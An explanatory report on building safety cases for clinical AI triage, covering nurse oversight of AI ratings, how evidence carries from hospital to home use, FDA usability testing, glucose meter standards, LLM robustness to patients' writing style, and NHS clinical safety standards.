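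A second person can also check the AI's work. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them whether the AI or a radiologist had read first raised the share of AI-first readings in which they corrected a mistake from 13.6% to 19.1%.

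Most of that benefit came from removing false alarms. First readers, human or AI, missed a cancer in 52 of the 1,760 paired readings, and the second readers found it in 20 of them. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, so the net gain was only seven cancers. The second readers could see the first reader's marks, which may have influenced them. On a ward, a second nurse who sees the system's rating before examining the patient would have the same problem.

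### Writing a claim that the hospital can test

The ward's argument should replace "a nurse reviews every rating" with a claim about what the review achieves. For example, it could say: "When the system rates a seriously ill inpatient 'not urgent', the nurse on duty gets a doctor to the patient within 30 minutes in at least 80% of cases, by day and by night." The figures are invented, but a hospital could find out whether a claim like this is true. It could also support each condition separately:

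| Condition | What the hospital could measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long nurses spend on a rating during the busiest shifts | They accept most ratings within seconds |
| Information | How often they examine the patient before accepting a rating | They usually accept ratings from the desk |
| Skill | How well they rate test cases without the system, every few months | Scores fall after the system arrives |
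| Willingness | How often they reject planted errors and correct ratings | They reject both about equally often |
| Ability to act | Time from a nurse's objection to a doctor's arrival | Doctors often come too late at night |

The hospital would plant errors only in rehearsals based on past cases, and it would need to plant many to estimate how often nurses catch them. If nurses caught 18 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could still be as low as 70%. If they caught 90 of 100, the rate would probably be above 80%, provided that the 100 tests covered many nurses and different kinds of emergency.

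The errors should also be rare, as they are in practice. In the invented example, about one "not urgent" rating in 37 is wrong on the ward. In the trials, the share of cases with wrong advice ranged from 4 in 18 to half. Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less watchful as a system becomes more reliable, so experiments with many errors may make staff look better than they are. On the other hand, participants may take less care when no real patient can be harmed. It is therefore risky to use a catch rate from a published trial in a hospital's argument.

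Once the system is running, the hospital can track how often nurses overrule it. *Augmentation or erosion* recommends studying these rates alongside clinical audits, since a rate near zero may mean either an accurate model or uncritical staff. The review also cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. Nurses could hardly do that for every rating, but the hospital could ask for reasons in a random sample.

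The hospital could instead make a claim about the nurse and the system together, such as "the ward misses fewer emergencies with the system than without it". Staff can be poor at catching an AI's errors and still do better with it overall. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, for instance, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with standard reading. A claim about the combined result is closer to what matters to patients, and the hospital can measure it without knowing exactly how nurses and the system affect each other. But it is little help in predicting what will happen when a new software version makes different mistakes or the ward loses two nurses, so the hospital also needs evidence on the separate conditions.

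### Can patients catch errors that staff miss?

Patients at home lack a nurse's training, but they know things a nurse doesn't, such as their usual blood pressure, which tablets they really take, and whether today's pain feels different from last month's. They are also always present, so they may notice that they are getting worse hours before a nurse's next round. NHS 111 callers who rang three or more times were more likely to have been under-triaged at first, which suggests that some patients sense when advice is wrong.

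The four errors in the test by Biro and colleagues show where this knowledge might help. One was a mistake in the name of a medicine, and a patient who had taken it for years might well notice. Two others were missed diagnoses, a blood clot and the child's ketoacidosis. A parent could see that the child was getting worse, but would probably not know that "stomach bug" was the wrong explanation. Patients are therefore more likely to catch wrong facts about themselves than wrong conclusions drawn from correct facts, and a missed emergency is often a wrong conclusion of this kind.

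A patient's check may also be less independent than a nurse's. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, warn that patients who favour one explanation may describe their symptoms in a way that steers the model towards it. A patient convinced that their chest pain is indigestion could leave out their breathlessness, get the answer they expected and see no reason to question it.

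No published trial seems to have compared how many planted errors patients and staff catch in advice about the patients' own illnesses. Until one has, the developer should claim only that home users can correct facts they know, and should test even that. The app could show users the medicines, conditions and readings behind its rating and ask them to confirm each one. In a trial, the developer could add a wrong medicine to the list and count how many people notice.

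Hospitals could use patients' knowledge too. If the ward system showed patients the facts it relied on, patients could correct errors such as a wrong medicine, while the nurse judged the rating. The hospital could also let patients and relatives call for a doctor themselves when they think a "not urgent" rating is wrong.

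## When is evidence from one setting enough for another?

A developer that has paid for a large hospital study will want to reuse it in the safety argument for its home app. Repeating every test in every new setting would be slow and expensive, and some repeats would add no new information. The developer therefore has to decide which hospital results also apply to patients at home.

Suppose the invented system's hospital study covered 6,000 adult inpatients, 1,200 of them seriously ill. Trained nurses took the readings, and researchers looked up each patient's records a week later. The system rated 1,080 of the seriously ill patients as urgent, a sensitivity of 90%.

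This study is good evidence in an argument about the ward, judged by the TEA Platform's measures of relevance, reliability and sufficiency. It is relevant because its patients and nurses are like those in the claim, and reliable because the researchers checked what happened to the patients. It is probably sufficient because, with 1,200 seriously ill patients, the true sensitivity is likely to be between 88% and 92%.

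A hospital study is much less relevant to a safety argument about home use than to one about hospital use. The developer should judge relevance before collecting more evidence, because ten more hospital studies would give a more precise estimate of the system's accuracy on inpatients without reducing the uncertainty about its accuracy on home users.

The number of participants needed also changes. If only 1% of home users are seriously ill, a study of 6,000 would include just 60 such people. If the system rated 54 of the 60 as urgent, its sensitivity would again be 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. The developer would need about 120,000 home users to match the precision of the hospital study. Linking app records to hospital records, as Marincowitz and colleagues did for NHS 111 callers, may be the only affordable way to follow so many people.

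### Checking a hospital study condition by condition

The developer can start by listing the conditions under which researchers got the hospital result. The main ones are who used the system, what readings went into it, how common and how advanced serious illness was, and how the researchers found out what happened to patients. The developer then checks whether each condition is different at home and whether the difference could change the result. If it could, somebody has to repeat the test on home users; otherwise, the developer keeps the result. The developer also has to add a test for any question that matters at home but that nobody asked in hospital.

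| Condition | Hospital study | Home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Version 2.1 on hospital computers | Version 2.1 on phones | Keep, once the same stored cases get the same ratings on phones |
| Users | Trained nurses enter the readings and see the rating | Untrained adults do both, then decide what to do | Add a test of whether lay users can do each task, and a trial of what they do next |
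| Inputs | Complete readings from hospital equipment | Readings from users' own equipment, some of them missing | Repeat with readings that users take themselves |
| Illness | 20% seriously ill, many of them plainly so | About 1% seriously ill, often at an early stage | Repeat the accuracy study on home users |
| Follow-up | Hospital records show nearly every outcome | Users may close the app and never return | Add a way to trace users, such as phone calls or linked records |

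Each difference that could matter is a defeater for the claim about the home until a test resolves it. A safety argument shouldn't rely, in place of a test, on an assumption that its author knows to be false. The TEA Platform's examples of assumptions include that users have completed mandatory training and that the training data match the data in real use. A hospital could check which ward staff have completed the training, but the developer already knows that users at home have had none.

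A cheap experiment can sometimes show whether a difference between the settings matters before anyone recruits patients. The developer could take the readings from the hospital study, add errors like those Nessler and colleagues found when patients measured their own blood pressure, run the system again and count how many ratings change. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the app would need more work before patients tried it at home. If it stayed at 90%, the developer would know only that the system tolerates one kind of error in inpatients' readings.

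Evidence from one setting is often more useful for ruling out a claim about another setting than for supporting it. A system that missed half the emergencies on a ward, where readings were good and patients were plainly ill, would be unlikely to do better in people's homes, so the developer could drop the claim about home use without a new study.

American device makers already face similar questions when they change a product. At a public briefing on the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff explained the steps. The maker first asks whether it has changed the interface, the intended users, uses or places of use, the training or the labelling. If so, it asks whether the change affects any critical task, meaning one where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. If it does, the maker considers whether to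 submit a new user test.

One of the staff's examples was software that detects lesions in the gut. Its maker improves the algorithm but leaves everything the user sees alone, so a short statement about use is enough. The home app is the mirror image, with the same algorithm but different users in a different place, and the maker would have to continue to the later questions. (The steps determine only what the maker sends to the FDA, not how much testing it should do.)

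A maker can sometimes submit a reasoned explanation instead of a new test. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes the FDA's condition that the explanation include "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective." The home app is unlikely to meet this condition, because the main risk control on the ward was a nurse, who is not present at home.

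### What can 15 users show?

In a user test, people try out the finished device, usually in a simulation, while observers look for mistakes that could hurt someone. The main American guidance on these tests is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). In the 2016 edition, the FDA recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and counted professionals and lay users as separate groups. The August 2026 revision kept this approach. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA still expects makers to test representative users from each distinct group, and Research Collective's list of the changes doesn't mention the number of participants.

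Fifteen nurses therefore can't stand in for 15 patients. The FDA's 2016 text also rules out some ways of making patients seem more capable than they are. If most real users will get no training, the participants should get none either. The maker's own employees shouldn't take part, except in rare cases. If participants make serious mistakes and the maker proposes a clearer manual, it has to test whether the new manual works.

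Simple arithmetic shows how much a test of this size can find. Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. Each participant, if picked at random, avoids it with probability 1 − p, so all 15 avoid it with probability (1 − p)¹⁵. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 participants reveal the problem | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
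|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

A test with 15 people is enough to find the common problems but will usually miss a rare one. Home blood pressure cuffs show two figures, and a user could type the lower one into the box for the higher one. If 1% of users did this, a test with 15 people would probably miss it, but 10,000 out of a million users would make the mistake. Even if none of the 15 makes a particular error, as many as 18% of users could still make it.

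The FDA defends the number 15 with an experiment by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with varying computer experience tried a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found on average 97% of the problems found by all 60 people, and the worst group found 90%. These percentages leave out any problem that affected none of the 60, and a problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of being left out this way.

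The FDA warns against relying on formulas like the one above, partly because they assume that every participant is equally likely to hit a problem, when people differ a great deal in skill and health. The calculation would still work if the developer could draw users at random, but people who volunteer for a test are rarely a random sample. Suppose one user in ten has poor eyesight and half of those misread the rating, so the problem affects 5% of all users. If nobody with poor eyesight signs up, the test can't find the problem. If the developer makes sure that five of the 15 participants have poor eyesight, the chance of finding it is 97%, compared with 54% for a random sample. The FDA asks for participants with the limitations that real users are likely to have, and gives the example of people with diabetes whose disease has damaged their eyes or nerves.

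Talking to participants after the test also helps, because it can reveal mistakes they nearly made. In a hypothetical case from the 2016 text, three people start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Two others get it right but say that the same screen confused them. If 5% of users make a mistake and another 10% nearly make it, a test that records both has a 91% chance of revealing the problem.

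A rare situation is easier to test than a rare mistake, because the developer can stage it. Few home users will ever see an "urgent" rating at three in the morning, but all 15 participants can face one in a simulation. The FDA wants makers to include such infrequent situations if a mistake could cause serious harm. If one person in five would misunderstand the rating, the test would almost certainly show it. But a simulation can't make an uncommon slip of the finger more frequent without changing what it measures.

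The FDA describes these tests as mainly qualitative. It uses them to find which parts of a design cause mistakes, not to estimate how often mistakes happen. In the safety argument for home use, a clean result could support the claim that the developer has looked for common problems and fixed those it found, but not the claim that fewer than one user in 1,000 makes a dangerous mistake. For rare errors, the developer needs controls that work no matter who makes the error, such as rejecting a blood pressure reading if the systolic figure is lower than the diastolic. It then needs records from real use to see which errors the controls miss.

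### Two standards for blood glucose meters

Blood glucose meters contain no AI, but they show what can happen when the same evidence is used for home and hospital. The meters measure the sugar in a drop of blood from a finger prick. People with diabetes use them at home, and hospitals use them too. For years the FDA recommended the same evidence for both uses. It now publishes two documents, *Blood Glucose Monitoring Test Systems for Prescription Point-of-Care Use* (2020) for meters used by professionals and *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020) for meters used by people at home.

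| | Professional meters | Home meters |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of readings within | 12% of the laboratory value, or 12 mg/dL when glucose is below 75 mg/dL | 15% of the laboratory value |
| Wider limit | 98% within 15%, or 15 mg/dL below 75 mg/dL | 99% within 20% |
| Range to cover | 10 to 500 mg/dL in hospitals | At least 50 to 400 mg/dL |
| People in the study | At least 350 patients for each type of blood sample, including at least 50 from each vulnerable group | At least 350 lay users, at least 10% of them new to meters |
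| Who operates the meter | At least nine members of staff, such as nurses | The lay users, with only the written instructions |

The professional limits are stricter for most readings because, the FDA explains, hospital patients may be acutely ill and staff use the readings to make critical treatment decisions. A falsely high reading can lead to too much insulin and dangerously low blood sugar. Illness and drugs can also interfere with the measurement, so the agency wants makers to test vulnerable groups separately.

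The readings in the home study come from people who have had no help, so a clumsy finger-prick counts against the meter. The looser figure for home meters therefore doesn't mean they are easier to make. The FDA wants them to be more robust because lay users differ widely in age, eyesight and dexterity, and their strips are stored in more varied conditions. It also asks makers to justify every reading that is more than 20% out, because users will perform billions of tests. An error rate of 1% would produce ten million bad readings in a billion tests.

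At low glucose levels, the home standard is the stricter one. When the true value is 60 mg/dL, a home meter should be within 9 mg/dL, while a professional meter may be out by 12. Low blood sugar can leave a person confused or unconscious, and someone at home may have nobody to notice, so a tighter limit for home meters makes sense. Evidence that a meter meets the hospital standard, which looks stricter overall, is therefore not enough to show that it meets the home standard for low readings, which matter most to a person alone.

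### From home into hospital

The FDA split its guidance on glucose meters partly because evidence for home use had failed to carry over to hospitals. Makers submitted most meters, even those for professionals, as home devices, and had tested them on people with diabetes who were otherwise healthy. Hospitals then used the meters on patients in every state of health, including some in intensive care, and nobody had checked how the meters performed on them. The FDA concluded that this could put patients at risk.

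Moving a glucose meter from home to hospital can also create an infection risk. A person at home has their own meter, but ward staff may use one for several patients, and traces of blood on it can spread hepatitis B. An accuracy study wouldn't reveal this risk, however many patients it covered, so the developer can find it only by asking what people do differently in the new setting.

Continuous glucose monitors, small sensors that people wear for days and that report a reading every few minutes, raise the same question. The FDA's guidance on home meters excludes them, so the limits in the table don't apply, but a hospital still has to decide what to do when a patient arrives wearing one. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin instead of in the blood. Showing that the two agree well in people going about their day is only weak evidence that they agree in a patient in shock,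 whose skin is getting much less blood. The hospital would also need to know whether any drugs it gives affect the sensor, and who will hear an alarm that goes to the patient's phone.

The hospital could respond by making a narrower safety claim. If nurses used the sensor only to notice that glucose was falling, and confirmed the value with a hospital meter before giving any insulin, the evidence from home would need to support much less.

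The hypothetical triage system would have a similar problem if its developer had started with the phone app and then sold it to wards. In home users, a normal pulse and temperature are fairly reassuring. On a ward, a drug may be slowing one patient's pulse and paracetamol may have lowered another's fever, so a system trained mainly on data from healthier people could miss that either is ill.

### Does the rater know who is asking?

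The safety of a chatbot's advice is also hard to judge because it can depend on who is asking. "Rest and drink plenty of water" is harmless advice for most people with a cough, but it could be dangerous for someone with heart failure whose doctor has told them to limit fluids. A rater who sees only the question and the answer can't tell whether the person asking has this condition.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much an answer's safety rating depends on who the user is. They put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular user. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles to represent users of low, medium and high vulnerability.

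The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. They scored about 4 for users of medium vulnerability who asked about health, and for users of low vulnerability they were at least as safe as the generic score suggested. Anyone deciding whether to release the chatbot would have missed the problem if they had seen only an average rating.

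Including the user's circumstances in the question solved only part of the problem. When the researchers added as many as five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below what the rater gave without a profile. The choice of facts didn't seem to be the cause, because for health questions the five that people said they would be most likely to mention were almost the same as the five that professionals considered most important. Five facts may be too few, or the models may have used them poorly.

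The main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's scores against those of human experts. o3 may give almost any advice a lower score when it is shown a description of a poor, isolated and chronically ill person. The researchers trust the direction of the effect more than its size. Clinicians could settle this by rating a sample of the answers with and without the description of the person.

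Even if the true drop is smaller than two points, any panel that rates the home app's advice should know who each user is, what medicines they take and whether they live alone. If clinicians rated the advice with hospital inpatients in mind, with a nurse at the bedside, those ratings would have to be redone.

### The same illness in different words

Patients also write differently from nurses and from the people who set medical exams. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this changes a model's advice. According to MIT News, the researchers altered patient messages without changing the medical content. They swapped or removed signs of gender, added colourful or uncertain language, or inserted typing errors and extra spaces.

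Medical Economics reports that all four models, including GPT-4, were 7 to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage the problem at home when their messages had been altered. For a triage system, this is the dangerous kind of error. *Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* reports that the changes affected women more, and that more women were wrongly told not to seek care. Gourabathina was surprised that even blank space made a difference.

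Experience with human staff is a poor guide to how an AI will perform. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did in response to gender and writing style. A telephone service whose nurses cope well with rambling messages therefore has little evidence that an AI would cope with them too.

The information patients omit or insist on can matter as much as how they write. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o became less accurate when the question included someone's wrong opinion, stated confidently, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost more accuracy when the patient's medical history was missing. A patient may leave out history that a nurse's notes would usually include.

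All these models are old, and current ones may be much more consistent. The developer could check this cheaply for every new version by rewriting 1,000 real messages in several styles and counting how often the rating changes. Unlike an accuracy study, this test doesn't require following up with patients. If two versions of a message describe the same illness but get different ratings, at least one rating must be wrong, even if the developer doesn't know the correct one.

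A model that gives the same answer however a message is written isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that answered "not urgent" to everything would do that perfectly. The developer also shouldn't aim for a model that ignores style completely, because typing errors from someone who normally writes clearly may be a sign of confusion, which can be a symptom of the illness the app is supposed to catch.

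## How have safety cases for clinical AI dealt with their setting, and who writes them?

Researchers at the University of York and their partners have published some of the most detailed public work on arguing that clinical AI is safe. They have studied AI-controlled drug infusions in intensive care, an automated telephone service called Dora, and software that talks with patients. Only the work on that software produced a full safety case. The Dora team built an ethics assurance case, and the infusion team interviewed people who would use, make or regulate the technology.

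### From a missed symptom to a training phrase

Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis, sorts the ways such software can fail by the part that fails:

| Part | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Wrong words | "Benazepril", a blood pressure drug, becomes "Benadryl", an allergy drug |
| Understanding | Wrong meaning, or none | A caller reports that her husband is losing consciousness, and the software asks for his name |
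| Decision-making | Wrong action | The software ignores something the patient mentioned earlier |
| Response | Unclear or long-winded reply | A stock sentence doesn't fit the conversation |
| Interface | Poor guidance | The software keeps repeating that it doesn't understand |
| Hardware | No usable signal | The microphone is muted or the battery runs out |

Aftab treats users and their surroundings as causes of these failures, and notes that the causes can combine. Software that recognizes accented speech in a quiet room may fail when the same person calls from a noisy one. A developer who tests accents only in a studio, and background noise only with native speakers, therefore hasn't tested the combination found in many homes.

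One of Aftab's prototypes shows how much the absence of a clinician can matter. It calculates a daily insulin dose for women with diabetes in pregnancy by multiplying their weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. A 70 kg woman in her third trimester would get 63 units. If she entered her weight in pounds (154) and the software treated it as kilograms, she would get 139 units. Rejecting implausible weights wouldn't catch this error, because some people do weigh 154 kg. A clinician might notice that the patient in the room weighs much less, but the prototype has no such check. Aftab's remedies include asking explicitly for kilograms and making the user confirm the figure before the calculation.

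The prototype's safety argument also claims that the software can detect when it may have misunderstood, but Aftab openly leaves this claim unsupported. A separate experiment tested one way to do this, using an uncertainty score that averaged about 0.1 for sentences about familiar symptoms and 2.0 for sentences outside the software's training. But the unfamiliar sentences were about things like microwave warranties and casino odds. A sick person is more likely to mention a real symptom that the software was not trained on, which may be much harder to detect.

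The thesis ends with a working product, which Aftab calls Hinata to hide its identity. Hinata phones NHS patients after cataract surgery, asks about five warning symptoms, such as severe pain or flashing lights, and decides whether the patient needs to go back to the hospital. Its most serious hazards include failing to refer someone who needs help, which could cost a patient with a detached retina their sight. Aftab traces this hazard down to the training data:

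1. Hinata fails to refer a patient because it misclassifies an answer, for example by taking a description of new floaters as "no".
2. It may do so because it learned from too few examples, or from wrong ones.
3. The system must therefore switch to a safe fallback when its confidence in an answer is too low.
4. The language model must recognise at least 90% of answers that report a critical symptom.
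5. The training data must include at least 20 different phrases for each symptom. The developers must also retrain the model on new conversations, with patients' consent, at least every quarter or when its accuracy in use drops by more than 3%.

A reviewer can follow this chain in either direction, for example from the requirement for 20 phrases back to the risk to a patient's eye. The numbers have weaker support. The 20 comes from experience with similar models, and the developers and other stakeholders agreed on the 90% in discussions informed by the company's statistics.

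A 90% target allows the model to miss one report in ten, so other controls have to catch those misses. Hinata reads its summary back to the patient, and human reviewers check some calls. Workshop participants rated the chance of a missed referral as low largely because of these controls. However, the reviewers check only the calls in which Hinata's confidence was low and a routine sample of the others. They will see a confident error only if the call is in that sample. Human review is therefore weakest for confident errors, which Aftab identifies elsewhere in the thesis as a particular danger.

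The safety case also includes separate arguments that speech recognition, understanding, decision-making and response each contribute little to the hazard, and it treats these functions as independent. But Aftab's table of failures lists errors that pass from one function to the next. If speech recognition got 95% of answers right and the model then interpreted 90% of those correctly, only about 86% of answers would be handled correctly. Supporting the top claim requires testing whole calls, made on ordinary phones in ordinary homes.

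The top claim in Hinata's safety case is that the system is acceptably safe for follow-up after surgery "within the defined clinical pathway". The context refers readers to other documents for the intended use, the patients and the surrounding conditions. The argument then divides into one claim for each of four hazards. None of the four claims covers whether real patients and homes match the description, so a reviewer could easily assume that somebody has checked, which is the mistake Graydon warns about.

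Aftab showed the safety case to three people: the product's chief technology officer and two clinicians who knew the follow-up service. They found the hazards realistic. One clinician, a medical director, valued the safety case as a "governance wrapper" that could help show a hospital board that staff had dealt with the risks. The technology officer thought the structure forced people to cover everything, and called a good spread of training data probably the most fundamental part of safety. Both the medical director and the technology officer saw a human fallback as essential.

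These opinions are encouraging, but they come from people with a stake in the service and were gathered in about 70 minutes of interviews. Aftab acknowledges that the sample was small and that no patients helped to identify failures or review the safety case. This matters for a phone service because patients know the most about the setting in which they take the calls. Clinicians can judge whether a symptom such as floaters matters, but they are less likely than patients to know that there may be children shouting in the background.

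### Dora: at home, but on the hospital's list

Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, studied Dora, an automated voice service from the company Ufonia that phones patients for routine consultations, most often after cataract surgery. By 2023, 12 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) had commissioned it.

Dora combines the two settings. The patient is at home with no clinician on the line, but the hospital decides whom to call and agrees a written procedure with each clinical team. Ufonia checks the quality of the calls and sends the results to the hospital. For some types of call, a clinician reviews every result. The hospital knows who each patient is, so it can try again if one doesn't answer, which the developer of an ordinary phone app usually can't do.

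This matters because many patients don't complete the call. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients answered and completed the conversation, and 445 of them (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Those 445 were 44% of everyone Dora called. Some of the other 273 patients may have been out, but some may have been deaf, confused or too unwell to talk. A safety argument based only on completed calls would leave them out.

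Early results for completed assessments are good. Dora's sensitivity was 94% (plausible range 85% to 98%) and its specificity was 86%, measured against an ophthalmologist who didn't know Dora's decisions.

In their ethics assurance case, Kaas and colleagues go beyond safety and argue that nobody affected by Dora could reasonably object to its use. To support this, they looked at patients, clinicians, hospitals and Ufonia itself, and considered who benefits, who might be harmed, who has less freedom to decide, and whether the overall balance is fair.

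They concluded that the main risks to patients, such as missed complications and calls to the wrong person, were adequately controlled. They also found a benefit that a study of individual calls would miss. At one service, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the target after it introduced Dora was three to four weeks. Patients who can't use Dora, perhaps because they don't speak English, might therefore see a clinician sooner too.

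Several questions remained open:

- Clinicians may gain time for harder work, or they may burn out because Dora takes all the easy cases. Trainees may lose practice at routine calls.
- Frontline clinicians have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora, but could get the blame when it makes a mistake. Kaas and colleagues want hospitals and regulators to make clear who is responsible.
- Patients with complex needs, or who are isolated or uncomfortable on the phone, may get worse care. Possible remedies include offering a human call instead, or a number to ring with concerns.
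- Nobody had yet compared Dora's safety with that of human callers in the same service.

The six people who wrote the paper, three from York and three from Ufonia, also did the workshop analysis. They planned to involve patients, frontline clinicians and regulators later. Until they do, the claim that nobody could reasonably object has little support, because most of the people who might object haven't had the chance to.

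### What nurses do when they check a pump

A hospital ward is easier to describe than thousands of homes, but a written description of a ward can still leave out something important. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed four patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. They asked about a future insulin pump that would adjust the dose by itself for a 68-year-old intensive care patient with diabetes and sepsis.

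In the written scenario, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts the pump, regularly reviews the patient's blood sugar and changes the dose when the protocol calls for it. These all look like tasks a machine could take over.

A nurse on the unit described the work differently. She checked the pump while doing something else for the patient, as part of a general assessment, rather than going to it just to adjust it. She could sometimes see that a patient was about to get worse before she could point to a number. She thought automating the adjustment "would probably only free up seconds". Sujan has since written that a pump check is also a way to find out how the patient is really feeling.

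A hazard analysis based on the written procedure would therefore miss a control, the nurse's regular check on the patient. The new pump could give the right dose every time and still make the unit less safe if nurses came to the bedside less often. The hospital could address this by making the check a separate task, with its own claim and evidence, before it installs the pump.

One nurse's account doesn't show how often these looks prevent harm, and watching nurses at work would give stronger evidence than interviewing them. But the interview was enough to reveal a question missing from the written procedure. The home has no written procedure to compare with what people actually do, though it may also have unwritten controls. For example, a daughter who phones every evening may notice when her father sounds confused, but she may stop asking how he is if he tells her that the app has already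 checked him.

Staff also asked about the limits of the pump's context. A member of the hospital's education staff wondered what would happen if the pump reached the protocol's maximum rate, say 4 ml of insulin solution an hour, and the patient's blood sugar still wasn't falling. Would the pump go on to 6, 8 or 12 ml an hour, and when would it warn somebody that something was wrong? A developer could set a fixed limit and an alarm, but alarms aren't a complete solution, because a member of intensive care staff can already hear more than 1,000 of them in a shift.

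### Two standards, two authors

In England, the NHS divides the work of arguing that a digital product is safe between two organisations. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital, GP practice or other organisation that deploys the product. Both organisations must assess the risks, keep safety records and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional.

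The division makes sense because the two organisations know different things. For the invented triage system, the developer can show how accurately version 2.1 rates past cases and state that it is meant for trained nurses. The hospital knows whether its night staff are trained and how long a doctor takes to arrive, so it can argue that its ward meets the developer's conditions and add hazards that the developer couldn't have known about.

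A risk can still be left out of both safety cases. The developer may assume that every hospital will have a second person check each rating, while a hospital may assume that the developer has shown the rating is safe without that check. They could avoid this if the developer listed each of its conditions separately and the hospital answered each one with evidence or a refusal.

The clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reports that a review of them began in December 2024, partly because of risks from AI. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* summarises 11 focus groups held in 2025. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but they found gaps on AI and thought that monitoring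 after installation needed strengthening and that current ways of making organisations comply were inadequate.

NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked, among other things, whether the standards should apply to medical devices, whether they cover a product's whole life, and how far to involve patients and the public. NHS England plans to publish a response with proposals for revising the standards. The 2018 versions were still in force when the consultation closed.

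Health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the 2018 versions of the two standards, which means taking them into account, even though the standards are described as mandatory. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for standards that organisations must comply with, and extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers, but the existing versions don't.

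### Who describes the home?

The division of labour works only if some organisation puts the product into use. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* addresses developers who want the NHS to adopt their technology. If a patient buys the invented app from an app store, the NHS hasn't adopted it, and there may be no hospital or GP practice to write the second safety case. The developer may still have a separate duty under medical device law to show that the app is safe.

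If a GP practice gives the app to its patients, the practice is again a deploying organisation. It can say who will get the app, what happens after an "urgent" rating and who will phone people who stop using it. But it can't describe each patient's home the way a hospital can describe a ward. The hospitals that use Dora are in a similar position, since they know their own procedures far better than they know who else is with a patient when the phone rings.

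For an app sold directly, the developer is the obvious candidate to write both safety cases, because nobody else has the data or the power to change the product. But the developer is also badly placed to write them. Participants told Sujan and colleagues that medical device makers tend to have only occasional contact with their users, often after something has gone wrong. A developer also has a commercial reason to assume that users are capable and will use the app somewhere quiet.

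One solution would be for the developer to describe the home in a separate document, as a hospital would describe its own setting when adopting the product. The developer could visit a varied group of users, including people who live alone or have poor hearing, and ask them to review the description. An independent body could then check the description before the rest of the argument. This would cost more than a desk exercise, but much less than a large clinical trial.

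A developer's safety case would also have to describe how its users vary, because a developer can't make its customers alike, whereas a hospital can state that trained nurses use the system and then make sure of it. The developer might state, for example, that 30% of users live alone and 5% can't read the screen without help. The safety argument would then need to cover those people or show that the app turns them away.

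### Keeping the case true after release

A safety case can become false even if the software doesn't change. For example, the trained nurses may leave, a telephone service may cut its hours, or an app designed for worried adults may become popular with parents of sick babies. Some participants in the infusion study wanted continuous monitoring so that developers could see whether an AI system was breaking the assumptions behind its safety case.

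Monitoring everything would be expensive, so the owner of a safety case could start with the context statements that would do most damage to the argument if they were wrong. For each one, somebody needs to know what sign to look for, how bad it must get before they review the case, and who has the power to act. For the invented system, a plan might include these entries (all the thresholds are illustrations):

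| Context statement | Sign to watch | What triggers a review | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward: trained nurses use the system | Training records and use of temporary staff | More than one shift in 20 has an untrained user | The hospital trains staff or suspends use on those shifts |
| Ward and home: the software is version 2.1 | Release records | Any change to the model, including retraining | The developer repeats tests; the hospital approves the update before installing it |
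| Home: users can take usable readings | Impossible or missing readings, and yearly visits to a sample of users | The share of unusable readings rises by half | The developer changes the instructions or stops rating incomplete readings |
| Home: users are adults | Age checks and messages that mention a child | Any serious incident involving a child, or a steady rise in such messages | The developer blocks this use or builds a new argument for it |
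| Home: a telephone nurse answers within five minutes | Waiting times, by hour | Two evenings in a month with longer waits | The telephone service adds staff; until then, the app sends urgent cases straight to hospital |

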